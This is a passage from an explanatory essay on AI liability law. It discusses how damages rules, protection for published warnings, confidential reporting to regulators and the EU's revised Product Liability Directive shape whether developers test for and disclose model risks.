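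Compulsory disclosure has worked better elsewhere. Allmendinger and colleagues also cite a study of US mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. A risk statement can be a paragraph about what might happen, without the counts of actual events that a safety record contains. Lawmakers would probably get more useful model cards by requiring the number of attempts and failures on stated tests instead of a "description of risks".

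### Extra damages for not looking

Courts or legislatures could also strengthen the financial incentive to disclose risks, for example by increasing the damages a developer owes when it fails to investigate a risk or tell customers about it.

The earlier example of a model that checks prescriptions shows how large these damages might have to be. On those invented figures, staying silent cost the company $0.6 million on average, while disclosing a risk it couldn't fix cost $1.2 million. Silence carried a 4% chance of harm. Suppose a court would impose the extra damages after half of all injuries. They would have to reach $30 million to make the two choices equally expensive:

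4% × 50% × $30 million = $0.6 million

This proposal would reward disclosure, but a court would have to decide which tests the developer should have run. Every general-purpose model has thousands of possible failures that nobody has tested for, and the relevant test will look obvious only after an injury. Developers might respond with long lists of trivial tests and warnings, which would make their cards even harder to use.

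Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to the liability rules, by judges or lawmakers, could adequately solve the problem, and instead calls for regulation in advance, with government bodies or neutral experts empowered to make sure that developers investigate risks properly. The article does propose one liability change that might help. If a model does something very similar to a serious crime, or clearly fails to meet legitimate expectations of safety, an injured person could take the case to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless. Ignorance would then protect the developer less, because the case would depend less on finding an incriminating memo.

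### Protecting developers that report candidly

A gentler approach is to reduce the legal risk of publishing warnings. In US federal courts, if a company fixes a dangerous product after an accident, the injured person generally can't use the repair to prove negligence, partly because companies might otherwise delay repairs. A similar rule could stop plaintiffs from using a published warning to prove that a developer acted recklessly.

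In the prescription example, suppose the law protected a company from punitive damages for any risk it had disclosed. The expected cost of disclosing the risk without fixing it would fall from $1.2 million to $0.3 million (3% × $10 million). That is half the expected cost of staying silent, so the company would publish the warning.

The company would also have less reason to fix the problem. Under the original rules, it would save money by disclosing and fixing the problem if the fix cost less than $0.45 million. With the protection, disclosing and fixing would cost $0.1 million plus the price of the fix, while the warning alone would cost $0.3 million, so the company would save money by fixing the problem only if the fix cost less than $0.2 million. If the fix cost between $0.2 million and $0.45 million, patients would get a warning but lose the safer product they would have had under the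 original rules.

Lawmakers could limit the protection to developers that also take reasonable steps to reduce the risk. Courts would then have to decide what was reasonable, so developers would still face some of the uncertainty that discourages them now. The protection would not reduce developers' fear of losing sales.

### Reporting to regulators in confidence

Developers may be more willing to report a failure to a regulator than to disclose it publicly. American pilots can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator waives some penalties for those who do. Chincholikar and Chawla note that in other safety-critical fields, the number of recorded incidents can depend heavily on whether people can report them confidentially or without punishment.

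California's public records law doesn't apply to incident reports filed under SB 53, but from January 2027 the state will publish combined figures without names. In the EU, companies that provide high-risk AI systems will also have to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public.

Confidential reports can help a regulator spot a pattern across several companies, but a hospital can't use them to decide which model to buy. The hospital can't learn from an annual total which model failed or how to avoid the same failure. Regulators could partly solve this by publicly warning about a model by name whenever customers can act to protect themselves.

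Even if a report is kept out of public records, a plaintiff could still request the company's copy during discovery, so a cautious lawyer might edit a confidential report almost as heavily as a public one. To encourage candor, the law might have to bar plaintiffs from using the report while still letting them use the underlying test logs.

### Europe's new evidence rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. A person who presents a plausible claim can ask a court to order a company to hand over relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

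This weakens the case for hiding a bad test result, because withholding it can be as damaging in court as revealing it. A company could try to avoid the rule by never running the test, since it can hand over only the evidence it has. The directive partly addresses this by letting a court presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that it is likely. A developer with no test records would struggle to argue against that presumption.

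The rules could still make model cards more cautious. European courts have traditionally given plaintiffs much less access to internal documents than American courts have, so developers in Europe had less reason to worry about what they wrote down. Their lawyers now have the same reason as American lawyers to discourage frank memos.

The directive also leaves out many failures that affect ordinary users and businesses. It covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data files, and only individuals can claim. A business that pays another year's fees because a model overlooked a deadline in a contract gets nothing. The directive also doesn't apply to free, open-source software that a developer supplies outside a commercial activity, which excludes many of the hobby projects on Hugging Face.
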